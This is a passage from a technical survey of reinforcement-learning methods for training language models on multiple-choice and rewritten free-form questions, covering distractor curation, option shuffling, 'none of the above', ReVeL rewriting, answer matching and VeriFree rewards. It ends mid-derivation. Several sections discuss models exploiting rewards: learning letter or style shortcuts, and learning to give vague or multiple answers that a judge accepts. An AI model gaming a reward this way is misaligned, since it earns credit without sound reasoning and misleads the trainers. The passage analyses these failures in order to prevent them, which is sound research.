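Shuffling the options once before training is enough to break a pattern like GPQA's, and further shuffling adds little if the model sees each question only once. Over repeated passes, however, a model could memorise that the answer to a certain question is E. *WildSci* (Liu, Nathani and colleagues, 2026) therefore reshuffled the options of its science questions in every epoch (pass through the data). This prevents the model from memorising the correct letter, but it can still memorise the text of the correct option, such as "nitrofurantoin".

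A trainer can also give every rollout in a group its own option order. Suppose a model always picks C when it does not know the answer. If all eight rollouts see the same order, they all get the same reward, and the group produces no update. If each rollout sees a different random order, C is right in some of them, and about 90% of such groups contain both right and wrong answers. The update then pushes the reasoning text in a random direction. On questions the model can sometimes solve, however, different orders help distinguish answers based on reasoning from answers based on the letter.

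Under Dr. GRPO, the expected update is the same whether or not the rollouts share an option order, because the rewards of the other rollouts shift the baseline without favouring any particular response. The choice affects only the noise in the update. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the weight of each group, so the choice can matter more under GRPO.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues tested a related method on Llama-3.1-8B. Each four-option question appeared in five orders with eight rollouts each. One run compared rollouts only within the same order, another compared all 40 together, and a third also gave a bonus for choosing the same option across orders. They then tested every question in all 24 possible orders. Consistency is the share of those orders in which the model gave its most common answer. Averaged over their three multiple-choice benchmarks,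 the results in per cent were:

| Training | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 63.8 |
| Five orders, compared separately | 61.9 | 75.2 |
| Five orders, compared together | 62.6 | 76.3 |
| Compared together, with the bonus | 63.1 | 77.3 |

Most of the improvement came with ordinary GRPO on reordered questions. The bonus for agreeing with the group's most common choice also has a drawback on hard questions. A right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, then agreeing adds 1 and disagreeing subtracts 1. If the most common choice is wrong, both it and the right answer total 0 (ignoring small terms for length and format), so the reward no longer favours the right answer over the most common one. Reshuffling on every pass, with one order per group, seems the best default.

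### Adding more options

To make lucky guesses rarer, the trainer has to change the options themselves. Guo and colleagues use the formula $\beta = (1-\lambda)s + \lambda/n$. Adding options reduces the blind-guessing term $\lambda/n$, and strengthening the distractors reduces $s$, the success rate of the other unsound rollouts.

Guo and colleagues tested the number of options first. They took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and made versions with two, four, six, eight and ten options by keeping the right answer and drawing distractors at random. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on 8,004 of the questions, with eight rollouts each, and tested every trained model on every version of the other 1,413. They chose Qwen2 over Qwen2.5 because of the concerns about contamination. The accuracies on the shortest and longest lists, in per cent, were:

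| Options in training | Llama, 2-option test | Llama, 10-option test | Qwen, 2-option test | Qwen, 10-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3 | 52.4 | 77.6 | 46.7 |
| 4 | 80.0 | 56.2 | 72.2 | 48.6 |
| 6 | 79.6 | 57.9 | 71.2 | 49.7 |
| 8 | 76.8 | 58.2 | 67.7 | 48.4 |
| 10 | 77.0 | 58.6 | 68.7 | 50.1 |

Models generally did best when the test had about as many options as the training questions. The number of training options made much less difference to the average over all five tests, which ranged from 57.2% to 59.2% for Qwen and from 63.1% to 66.1% for Llama. Guo and colleagues conclude that matching the number of options in the test is more important than having many. Qwen2.5-14B showed the same pattern. Training on two-option questions raised its ten-option score only from 62.6% to 62.9%, while training on ten-option questions raised it to 67.9%.

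Part of this looks like another habit of favoring certain letters. After training on two-option questions, both models chose A and B too often on ten-option questions, although the right answers were spread evenly from A to J. Shuffling cannot prevent this because the right answer to a two-option question is always A or B.

The advice to match the test is useful for a team preparing a model for an exam, but less so for a team whose users ask questions without options, because no number of options matches that. Guo and colleagues found that training with too few options usually did more harm than training with too many. They also trained on an equal mixture of all five versions, which on average did nearly as well as the best single number of options (66.0% against 66.1% for Llama, and 58.8% against 59.2% for Qwen). The mixture is a sensible default when the eventual format is unknown.

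If a question has too few options, a model can write more. Guo and colleagues cut questions to two options, then had different models write distractors to bring them back to ten. Qwen's own distractors raised its score on the ten-option test from 46.7% to 50.7%, slightly above the 50.1% it reached with the original ten options. Llama's own distractors raised its score from 52.4% to 56.1%, still short of the 58.6% it reached with the original options. Distractors from the much larger GPT-OSS-120B were hardly better, so the improvement probably did not come from a stronger model's knowledge.

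In a second comparison, from *WildSci*, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 28.8% on three science benchmarks after training on four-option questions, and 31.8% after training on versions with up to ten options. Liu, Nathani and colleagues attribute part of this gain to fewer lucky guesses, but they had also rephrased the questions and removed obvious clues, so the number of options was not the only difference. The gain was 4.4 points on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, and only 1.0 on a version of GPQA with four. One would also expect this difference if the model did better on tests whose format matched its training questions.

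More options did reduce false positives. Guo and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 judge the reasoning in 400 pairs of responses, and people then verified the verdicts. Right answers with flawed reasoning fell from 24.1% of responses with two options to 9.5% with ten. If $s$ had stayed the same, the formula would imply that about 36% of all responses were blind guesses and that, even with unlimited options, 5.9% of responses would be false positives. But $s$ probably fell too, since a longer list contains more wrong answers that a flawed argument can lead to.

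These rates are shares of all responses. Longer lists of options also make right answers rarer, so false positives fall less as a share of rewarded responses. For example, if accuracy fell from 78% to 50%, false positives would fall from 31% of rewarded responses to 19%.

### Which wrong answer matters

Guo and colleagues then kept the number of options at two and varied the distractor. They measured a distractor's strength as its share of the model's wrong answers:

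$$\hat s_j = \frac{\text{number of times the model chose distractor } j}{\text{number of times the model chose any distractor}}$$

Suppose a model answers the question about the pregnant patient eight times, picking nitrofurantoin three times, ampicillin four times and ceftriaxone once. Ampicillin then has a strength of 0.8, ceftriaxone 0.2 and the other options 0. A two-option question with a strong distractor would offer nitrofurantoin and ampicillin. One with a weak distractor might offer nitrofurantoin and doxycycline. A model can answer that version by remembering one fact about doxycycline.

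After training on such pairs, the models scored as follows on the ten-option test, in per cent:

| Distractor in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest for the model itself | 49.36 | 39.87 |
| Random | 52.44 | 46.66 |
| Strongest for DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.13 | 46.41 |
| Strongest for the model itself | 53.22 | 46.98 |

Strong distractors beat weak ones by 7.1 points for Qwen, mostly because the weak ones did so badly. The strongest distractor beat a random one by only 0.3 points for Qwen and 0.8 for Llama, differences that could easily be chance with 1,413 test questions. Removing useless distractors therefore seems more important than finding the most deceptive one. Even the best two-option runs scored at least three points below ordinary ten-option training.

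With weak distractors, the models soon answered many questions correctly in every rollout, so those questions no longer provided a training signal. The models' responses also became shorter. With strong distractors, more questions had a mix of correct and incorrect rollouts, and responses stayed longer.

A strong distractor for one model may not be strong for another. DeepSeek-V3.1 is much more capable than the models being trained, but the wrong answers it chose most often worked slightly worse as distractors than random ones. This supports the idea that a distractor is useful when it matches a mistake the trained model makes.

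### Replacing weak distractors

Iterative distractor curation is Guo and colleagues' procedure for improving a whole question set. It keeps the stem and the right answer and works on the distractors in four steps:

1. The model to be trained answers each question several times. Distractors that it chooses at least once count as effective, and the rest become candidates for replacement.
2. A generator model writes new distractors for the empty places. The trained model answers again, and the procedure keeps the new ones that attract at least one wrong answer.
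3. Once every place has an effective distractor, the generator writes a rival for the weakest one. The rival takes its place only if it proves stronger.
4. After seven rounds, the procedure picks the version with the most effective distractors. If several versions tie, it takes the one on which the model is least often right.

A new distractor might be another name for the right answer, so a language model compares each candidate with the answer key and rejects exact equivalents. Across 5,000 MedQA questions, it rejected 652 candidates on 222 questions, including "vitamin B1" where the answer was thiamine.

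This check is too narrow because the model is instructed to approve any candidate that differs in meaning from the keyed answer, even if the candidate is also correct. For the pregnant patient, the generator might propose fosfomycin, which doctors also use for bladder infections in pregnancy. It would pass because it is a different drug from nitrofurantoin. The procedure might then prefer it, because a well-informed model would often choose it. Training would then penalise sound reasoning on that question, much as it does when the answer key is wrong. There should be a separate check for whether a candidate could be defended as correct, ideally by a stronger model or an expert.

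The procedure takes little computation. For about 10,000 questions on eight H200 processors, Guo and colleagues report roughly 1.5 hours for all seven rounds, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training, though their times for single rounds add up to between about two and three hours. One reason it is fast is that they measure a distractor's strength by having the model pick an option immediately, without writing any reasoning. The model may therefore pick a distractor in this test that it would reject after reasoning.

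Their printed example, about a heart murmur in a man who recently had a heart attack, also raises doubts about how reliable the measurement is. At the start, the model never chose any of the three distractors. The paper describes the final distractors as significantly stronger, but they are the same three murmurs with the same wording. This may be a printing mistake. If not, the model's choices varied so much between rounds that the same options counted first as useless and later as effective.

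### How much curation helped

Guo and colleagues trained both models on MedQA and tested them on five medical benchmarks. They compared the curated questions with the original ones and with three ways of removing the options: deleting them from every question, deleting them only where the question still makes sense, and having a model rewrite each question. The average scores in per cent were:

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
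|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 39.39 | 48.63 |
| Original multiple choice | 40.89 | 49.45 |
| Options deleted everywhere | 40.83 | 50.46 |
| Options deleted where possible | 40.89 | 50.91 |
| Rewritten by a model | 40.36 | 50.49 |
| Curated distractors | 42.62 | 51.90 |

The paper's headline gains of 3.23 and 3.27 points are measured against the untrained models. Curation beat training on the original questions by 1.73 points for Qwen and 2.45 for Llama, and it beat the best conversion by 1.73 and 0.99 points. The largest improvement over training on the original questions was Llama's on MedQA itself, from 62.1% to 66.1%.

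The paper also includes a table of averages over three runs to show that the gains are stable. But the table's scores for training on the original questions, 39.33% and 48.59%, nearly equal those of the untrained models in the main table, both overall and on every benchmark, so the column seems to contain the wrong baseline. The repeated runs therefore support the claim that curated training beats no training, but not that it reliably beats ordinary training on the same questions.

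Two further experiments support the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 53.9% after training on the original questions and 55.1% with curated distractors it wrote itself. On the law questions in MMLU-Pro, the same model improved from 68.3% to 71.1%, averaged over three runs. That test set had only about 100 questions, so the difference is around three questions. Distractors from stronger models again gave no clear benefit. Llama did better with its own distractors (52.5%) than with those of any other model tested.

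In a sample of 200 response pairs, curation also reduced false positives from 26.0% to 11.0% of responses. This is the most direct evidence that better distractors make the reward more accurate, though the sample is small and a language model made the first judgment in most cases.

The biggest weakness is that four of the five tests are multiple choice, like the curated training questions. Models trained on the conversions learned one format and were tested mostly in another, which Guo and colleagues' own results on matching suggest is a disadvantage. They treat the fifth test, PubMedQA, as short-answer. Llama scored 77.6% on it after curation, slightly below the 77.8% for the original questions and the 78.3% to 78.8% for the conversions. Guo and colleagues attribute this to format, which is plausible, but the same explanation would apply equally to the four tests on which curation won. Qwen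 did best with curation even on PubMedQA, at 74.0%, so the results on that test are mixed.

PubMedQA is also a poor substitute for free-form questions, since its answers are only yes, no or maybe. In earlier experiments, Liu, Li and colleagues found that multiple-choice training can lower free-form scores. Showing that curation solves this problem would require testing the curated model on questions without options, such as "Which drug would you give this patient?"

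### Do harder options stop reasoning models?

Guo and colleagues' results seem to conflict with *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, which concludes that harder distractors are not a reliable defence, based on options-only scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Two Mistral models exploited MMLU-Pro, the harder set, more than MMLU.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the two studies measured different things. The exploitation test measured whether fully trained models could find clues in the options when the question was hidden. Guo and colleagues left the question visible and studied what kind of distractor makes training work better. A distractor can tempt someone who half understands the question and still look out of place to someone who sees only the options. MMLU-Pro also has the same distractors for every model, whereas curated distractors are chosen to fit one model's mistakes.

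However, Guo and colleagues' results do not show that the defence would work against a strong reasoning model. They trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters that were not reasoning models, and they measured the strength of curated distractors without any model reasoning. A model that improves during training may also learn to rule out distractors that were strong at the start. Even after curation, about one response in nine was a false positive.

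Curation could introduce a new clue. If people wrote the right answers and a model wrote all the distractors, the right answer may be the only option in a different style. A reasoning model could learn to pick the option with the different style, which would work on thousands of questions. A trainer should therefore repeat the options-only test after curation, and measure distractor strength again during a long run, with reasoning switched on.

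### Adding "none of the above"

When training a model, a trainer can also replace the correct option with "none of the above", as is already done in testing. As *None of the Others* (2025) points out, the model then has to reject every other option to be right. In training, this would penalise a model that makes a small calculation error and picks the closest number on the list.

As in the test, the new option should be right as often as any other. When questions have four options, it should replace the right answer in a quarter of them and a random wrong answer in the rest. Adding it as a fifth option to some questions and swapping it in on others would let the model tell the two kinds apart by counting the options.

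This design does not make elimination less profitable. Take a model that can always rule out two of the three original distractors but cannot tell the third from the right answer. On an ordinary question, it is right half of the time. With "none of the above" in place of a random option, there are two cases:

- In half of the questions, the new option replaces a distractor that the model could have ruled out anyway. Two plausible options remain, and the model is right half of the time.
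- In the other half, it replaces either the right answer or the difficult distractor. One plausible option remains next to "none of the above", and each is equally likely to be right.

The success rate is still 50%. A model that picks the option closest to its own faulty result does worse, because it is always wrong on the quarter of questions where the right answer is missing.

Little direct evidence exists on RLVR with a "none of the above" option, but tests of existing models suggest that it could be hard to learn. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports that eleven models still chose a wrong option between 12% and 97.5% of the time when the right answer was deleted and they were told they could answer "none". *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) reports that video models gave "none of the above" very little probability and chose a distractor with almost the same confidence as when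 the right answer was present.

Strong distractors make models less likely to choose "none of the above" when it is right. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models correctly chose it 93% to 100% of the time when the other options were random. With the original distractors, the rate was only 7% to 37% on questions about European human rights cases. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found the same contrast with images. Two models nearly always chose "none of the above" when the distractors came from unrelated domains, but only 20% and 11% of the time when the options were similar. They also sometimes chose it when the right answer was still listed.

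GRPO gets few useful groups when the model rarely picks the correct option. If "none of the above" is correct and the model picks it 7% of the time, only 44% of groups of eight contain it, and the rest produce no update. A lone correct answer in a group gets a large advantage, whether the model rejected the other options for good reasons or guessed. The trainer would be adding hard questions on which much of the reward is luck. It may help to start with easier distractors, on which models already use the option well, and strengthen them later.

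A "none of the above" option can also help filter questions before training. Liu, Nathani and colleagues had two models each answer every new *WildSci* question four times, with an extra option for "none of the above" or an unanswerable question. They removed questions for which most of the models chose it. This check takes little compute, but it will miss many broken questions because models so rarely choose such an option when the right answer is missing.

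As in testing, the replacement suits only questions with a definite answer. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) gives examples such as a sum or the chemical symbol for gold.

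## Rewriting multiple-choice questions as free-form questions

Better distractors make guessing less likely to succeed, but removing the options prevents more lucky guesses, because a model that has to write "nitrofurantoin" itself will rarely do so by luck. However, many questions make no sense without their options, and a program can no longer grade an answer by comparing two letters.

### Which questions survive without their options

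Liu, Li and colleagues found that multiple-choice training can lower free-form scores. They also measured how many questions can be answered without their options, using 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and 900 from MMMU. Simple rules and a language model first removed questions that depend on the options, ask for an opinion or are too vague. The model then checked whether each remaining question has only one right answer. 48.9% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 44.1% of the MMMU questions passed. In a hand-checked sample, the filter's error rates were between 2% and 4%.

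Some of the rejected questions were unfinished sentences, such as "The letter E in the diagram represents…". Others had several right answers, only one of which was among the options. The most obvious ones referred to the options directly, with phrases like "which of the following".

Questions that contain "which of the following" are of two kinds. "Which of the following statements about the kidney is true?" has countless right answers once the options are removed, and nothing in the question indicates which one is in the answer key. "Which of the following drugs would you give this patient?" only needs rewording. This distinction probably explains much of the difference between studies in how many questions they keep. Cocchieri and colleagues reworded their questions before discarding any, and kept nearly all of MedQA. The filter used by Liu, Li and colleagues would probably discard many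 medical questions, because its instructions treat "best" and "most likely" as signs of a subjective question. It could reject the question about the best treatment for the pregnant patient, even though doctors largely agree on the answer.

Filtering out questions that depend on their options also changes the mix of subjects. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, lost more than half of their questions to filtering. Science and engineering made up a larger share of the rest, because questions in those fields more often have a single answer. A trainer who drops every question that depends on its options may end up with little law or history.

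### The ReVeL pipeline

ReVeL (Rewrite and Verify by LLM) is Liu, Li and colleagues' method for keeping the other half. A rule first picks out the questions with numerical answers. A language model sorts the rest into three more types, and a separate prompt for each type tells it how to rewrite them:

| Type | Original question | Rewritten question | New key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | What are the efficiency and power of this refrigeration cycle? (options such as "4.87, 30.8 kW") | Asks for two numbers separated by a comma, with the power in kilowatts | 4.87, 30.8 |
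| Keyword | Who made the vehicle in the picture? (five options) | The same, without options | BMW, BMW AG or Bayerische Motoren Werke |
| Open answer | "Goya created this work while" (four possible endings) | Asks what professional position Goya held at the time | Working as the court painter to the king of Spain |
| True/false list | What will this car do next? (five descriptions) | Asks whether each description is true or false | True, False, False, False, False |

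Moving the units into a numeric question leaves a bare number to compare. For a keyword question, the model lists the acceptable variants, and a further check rejects answers that are too long or too broad for keyword matching. The true/false list is for questions that cannot stand without their options. Only open answers need a judge model. On four benchmarks, the questions divided as follows, in per cent:

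| Benchmark | Numeric | Keyword | True/false list | Open answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA (physics and chemistry with images) | 39.0 | 6.6 | 50.3 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 31.3 | 33.5 | 18.2 | 17.0 |
| MME-RealWorld (everyday scenes) | 3.3 | 55.7 | 12.6 | 28.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.7 | 19.6 | 19.9 | 20.8 |

Rules can therefore grade between 72% and 96% of the questions. Liu, Li and colleagues tested the grading on 600 responses, comparing ReVeL with a judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, that graded all of them. ReVeL was right 98.5% of the time and the judge 97.3%. ReVeL accepted 0.3% of the wrong answers, while the judge accepted 2.0%, and each rejected between 3% and 4% of the right ones.

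On MMMU, however, ReVeL rejected 6.8% of the right answers, while the judge rejected none. Rules are less reliable when an answer can be written in many ways. For example, a range from 1.30 to 40.45 can appear with a dash, a tilde, the word "between" or a LaTeX symbol.

Rewriting can also change what a question tests. The new Goya question reveals that the answer is a professional position, which rules out two of the original options, political exile and studying in Rome. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which trains models on generated forecasting questions, uses a second model to remove hints that reveal the answer. The same step would make sense when rewriting multiple-choice questions.

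A worse error is a rewrite whose right answer no longer matches the key, because sound reasoning then gets no reward. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had people check rewrites that had already passed a review by other models. The rewrite kept the original meaning in 97.8% of the annotators' judgements, but it kept the answer in only 91.7% and contained all the necessary information in 90.7%. Microsoft AI rewrites each question three times and drops it when the versions disagree, which should catch some of these errors, but not a mistake that all three versions share.

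### Training on rewritten questions

Liu, Li and colleagues trained their two models with GRPO on the original multiple-choice questions or on ReVeL's versions. These are the average scores over the four benchmarks, in per cent:

| Training questions | 7B, with options | 7B, free-form | 3B, with options | 3B, free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 28.5 | 36.6 | 21.3 |
| Original multiple choice | 47.8 | 24.7 | 40.5 | 19.7 |
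| Rewritten by ReVeL | 46.8 | 34.0 | 40.7 | 28.0 |

The 7B model scored one point lower on multiple-choice tests and more than nine points higher on free-form tests when trained on rewritten questions instead of the originals. The 3B model's multiple-choice score did not drop. Training on rewritten questions from a second dataset brought the free-form averages to 32.4% and 29.0%.

However, the same pipeline produced the training questions and the free-form tests, so some of the gain may be practice with ReVeL's formats. The 3B model's largest gain by far was on EMMA, from 5.7% to 18.6%, and half of the EMMA questions are true/false lists. Adding the dataset's own free-form questions to the rewritten ones also lowered both models' free-form averages by 0.8 to 1.0 points. This fits better with the models needing practice with ReVeL's layout than with them mainly needing practice in answering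 without options. A free-form test from another source would show how much of the improvement extends beyond ReVeL's formats. Guo and colleagues found that their conversions hardly helped Qwen2-7B, but they tested it mostly on multiple-choice questions.

### What a model can still guess

A true/false list with five statements has 32 possible answers, so a model that guesses each statement at random gets the whole list right about 3% of the time. But if exactly one statement is true and the model guesses accordingly, only five answers remain, and it is right 20% of the time, the same as with the original five-option question. Elimination also works as well as before, since every option is still in the prompt.

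When a single-answer question is turned into a list of true-or-false statements, exactly one statement is true. Untrained models do not seem to rely on this pattern. In 63% of the lists that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong on one benchmark, it marked more than one statement as true. But a model trained on such lists could easily learn the pattern. Varying the number of true statements would remove it, but someone would have to write and check the new statements.

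A free-form question can also have very few plausible answers. A model can guess the answer to "Does the pressure rise or fall?" half of the time, even without a list of options. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* avoids yes/no forecasts partly for this reason, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists true-or-false and multiple-choice questions among the tasks whose few possible answers make rewards noisy. Moonshot AI's test of guessing without reasoning can catch such questions.

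### Simpler conversions

*FEVO*, the project on financial models, used DeepSeek-R1 to write new questions based on the individual options of an old one. This approach could turn the question about the pregnant patient into one question about the right treatment and another about why doctors avoid ciprofloxacin in pregnancy. This produces more training data, but the original answer key doesn't cover the second question, so the trainer has to rely on the model for that answer. *FEVO* therefore kept a question only if it was clear, solvable and complete, and its answer was easy to check.

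Their grader compares answers by rule, and a language model rechecks long answers that fail. The model can overturn a rejection but not an acceptance, so the grader recovers right answers that the rules rejected but also lets some wrong ones through. After reinforcement learning on the converted questions, the average score over seven tests rose from 76.7% to 85.0%. They did no comparison run on the original multiple-choice questions, so how much the conversion contributed is unknown.

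Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CrossThink*, compared training on free-form questions only with training on a mixture that kept the multiple-choice questions as they were. To make the free-form questions, they deleted the options, discarded questions that were incomplete without them, and kept only free-form answers of at most ten words. A program then compared the answers with the key. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 56.9% over seven benchmarks after training on free-form questions only, and 55.7% after training on the mixture.

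The paper attributes the difference to less guessing, but the evidence is weak. Scores rose on four of the seven benchmarks and fell on the other three. More than half of the difference comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition mathematics problems, where the model solved two more. The comparison is better evidence that removing the options does no harm on multiple-choice tests, since five of the benchmarks use that format.

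Akter and colleagues acknowledge that exact string matching is brittle. If the key is "Sky is blue", a model that writes that the sky is generally blue most times gets no credit. In *SanSi* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a question-answering model to write longer answers, such as "Dr. Socrates (1935)" instead of "Dr. Socrates". In one setting, the share of answers that matched the key exactly fell from 32.5% to 9.6%, while the share that a judge model accepted went from 37.0% to 37.5%. Exact matching would have credited about 88% of the right answers before training but only about a quarter afterwards. Rewarding exact matches would encourage a model to keep its answers short, but the model would also miss rewards for good reasoning along the way.

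### Letting a model compare the answers

Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching. The tested model gets only the question, and a second model, the matcher, checks whether the tested model's answer means the same as the reference answer. This is easier than judging an answer without a reference, because the matcher does not have to solve the problem.

They compared several ways of grading with a reliable rule-based checker on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics. They measured agreement with Scott's $\pi$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

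| Grading method | Agreement ($\pi$) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 as matcher, with the key | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters as matcher, with the key | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the key | 0.72 |
| Model must accept the right option and reject each wrong one | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

A tiny model with the answer key outperformed a very large model without it. The fourth row is relevant to ReVeL because judging options one at a time resembles answering a true/false list. This format came closer to measuring free-form ability than ordinary multiple choice did, but it was still a poor substitute.

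People graded 800 responses each from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, whose answers are often in words. Small matchers agreed with the human graders almost as well as the graders agreed with one another. These results cover only questions with a single right answer. Matching added little to the total computation, because models wrote shorter responses when they had no options to go through.

Researchers already use answer matching as a reward. In one of the runs in *AlphaBet* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with fixed weights judged the answers to 52,183 free-form forecasting questions. But Chandak and colleagues did not test how accurate matchers remain when a model trains against them. They warn that such a model might give vague answers or several answers at once, and a model that answers "nitrofurantoin or ampicillin" is still guessing between two options.

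### Judge errors compared with guessing

The formulas for sound and unsound reasoning show how good a judge has to be. Suppose again that sound reasoning always produces the right answer. With four options and blind guessing, the gap $\alpha - \beta$ is then 0.75. If unsound reasoning never produces the right answer without options, $\alpha$ is the share of right answers the judge accepts, and $\beta$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts.

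The table uses the error rates from ReVeL's test of 600 responses. In the last row, a fifth of the questions are true/false lists with five statements, as in MMLU-Pro. Exactly one statement in each list is true and the model guesses which one, so $\beta = 0.8 \times 0.003 + 0.2 \times 0.2 \approx 0.042$.

| Question and grading | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Gap | False share of rewards at 20% sound reasoning | At 5% |
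|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options, blind guessing | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.75 | 50% | 83% |
| Free-form, judge model only | 0.964 | 0.020 | 0.94 | 8% | 28% |
| Free-form, ReVeL's mixed grading | 0.968 | 0.003 | 0.97 | 1% | 6% |
| The same, with a fifth true/false lists | 0.968 | 0.042 | 0.93 | 15% | 45% |

Even the plain judge model produces far fewer false rewards than a 25% guessing rate. It would have to accept about 21% of wrong answers before the gap shrank to 0.75. The guessable lists do more damage than the judge's mistakes, so a trainer should worry about them first. On very hard questions, even if the judge is wrong only 2% of the time, false rewards make up a noticeable share of all rewards because so few rollouts are correct.

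The comparison is too favorable to the judge in one respect. Lucky guesses don't reinforce any particular way of writing, but a judge that accepts vague answers may accept them every time, so a model that rarely gives such answers can learn to give them often. The 2% rate comes from models that had not trained against this judge, and it could rise during training.

A trainer can check for this by periodically having people or a stronger judge grade a sample of accepted answers. Limiting the length of answers also makes it harder to list several. In *SanSi*, the share of hedged answers stayed at or below 0.7% with every reward tested, so longer answers are not always attempts to guess several times.

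### Training without a judge

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, avoid the judge altogether. In their method, VeriFree, the model writes its reasoning $c_i$ but not its answer. The program inserts the reference answer $a^*$ after the reasoning and calculates how probable the model finds it. That probability is the reward, and the advantage compares it with the average for the other rollouts:

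$$r_i = \pi_\theta(a^* \mid q, c_i), \qquad A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Suppose, on the free-form question about the pregnant patient, an argument about safety in pregnancy makes the model 70% likely to write "nitrofurantoin", while some general remarks make it 10% likely. VeriFree uses these probabilities as the rewards, 0.7 and 0.1. An ordinary checker would give the general remarks a reward of 1 in one rollout out of ten and 0 in the rest. The expected reward is the same, but VeriFree's reward doesn't depend on which final answer the model happens to sample. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the right answer has only one possible wording, VeriFree's update is the same on average as the ordinary one and never noisier.

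VeriFree's update also trains the model to write the reference answer after its reasoning, with weight $r_i$. Two related methods always give this part full weight. If a faulty calculation ends in 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, they still train the model to write 6 after it. VeriFree gives this training little weight, because the model assigns 6 a low probability at that point.

In principle, the same reward would help with multiple-choice questions too. On a four-option question, reasoning that doesn't favor any option would get a reward of about 0.25 every time, instead of 1 in about a quarter of rollouts and 0 in the rest. In a group of such rollouts, the advantages would be close to zero, so the update would hardly change the reasoning text, though it would still make the right answer somewhat more probable. The model would still be rewarded for eliminating wrong options, since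 ruling out two of them would raise the reward to 0.5.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions with short answers. For comparison, they used a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. The scores on MMLU-Pro, in per cent, were:

| Model size | Before training | With verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| 4B | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| 8B | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |

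VeriFree roughly matched the verifier while using less memory and computation. But these tests are multiple choice, so they are weak evidence about free-form answers. The method also depends on the wording of the key. If the key is "nitrofurantoin", sound reasoning that leads the model to favor the brand name "Macrobid" gets too low a reward. In a mathematics experiment, adding equivalent answers improved the results slightly. The benefit might be larger in medicine or law, where keys are harder to standardize.

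### Mixing the two formats

Some developers combine multiple-choice and free-form questions in one training run. Qiu, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Training Medical QA Models Based on Mixed Rewards*, argue that the clear rewards from multiple-choice questions can stabilize training on free-form questions, whose rewards are noisier. They report that the mixture consistently improved medical question answering across model sizes. *EVA* (2026) also uses both formats, to train models that answer questions about videos. For multiple-choice questions, the reward depends on whether the model found the relevant frames, which makes guessing less useful. For free-form questions, it depends on how many words and phrases the answer shares with the answer key.

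Counting shared words is a poor way to grade short factual answers. "Ciprofloxacin is the best drug for this patient" shares seven of its eight words with "Nitrofurantoin is the best drug for this patient", so a dangerous answer would earn most of the reward. Mixing formats does not require it, since a matcher or ReVeL's rules could grade the free-form part.

The clearest comparison of formats comes from supervised fine-tuning, which involves no rewards. Liu, Zheng and colleagues wrote each question as multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended, and trained GLM4-9B on different mixtures. The scores in per cent were:

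| Training data | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Right in all four formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
| A random 30% of questions in all four formats, the rest multiple choice | 51.6 | 30.7 | 17.0 |
| All questions in all four formats | 52.7 | 34.2 | 19.6 |

The second and third rows used the same number of training examples, so the difference in results came from the extra formats. Multiple-choice training did not improve open-ended answers, even though no guess could earn a reward. Lucky guesses therefore cannot be the only reason that gains on multiple-choice questions fail to carry over to free-form ones, and a model trained with a multiple-choice reward that guessing cannot earn might still be weak at free-form questions.

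Converting only some of the questions still gives part of this benefit. When just 10% of the questions were in all four formats, the share that the model answered correctly in every format rose to 16.2%. The gains were much smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that the researchers had not rewritten. Open-ended accuracy on those tasks rose from 23.4% to 24.6% after training on all formats and fell to 22.3% after training on multiple choice only.

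## Changing the reward: penalties, abstention and weighting

A trainer can also keep the questions as they are and change the scoring. Many exams discourage guessing with negative marking. On a question with $n$ options, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer costs $1/(n-1)$ points, so a blind guess earns nothing on average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot 1 \;-\; \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1} = 0$$

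With four options, the penalty for a wrong answer is a third of a point. The rule is easy to add to a training program, but it has no effect under GRPO if every answer is either right or wrong.

### Why negative marking alone has no effect

Take any reward that pays $R$ for a right answer and a smaller amount $W$ for a wrong one. It equals $a r_i + b$, where $r_i$ is the ordinary reward of 1 or 0, $a = R - W$ and $b = W$. The group's average becomes $a\bar r + b$ and its standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$, so the advantage is

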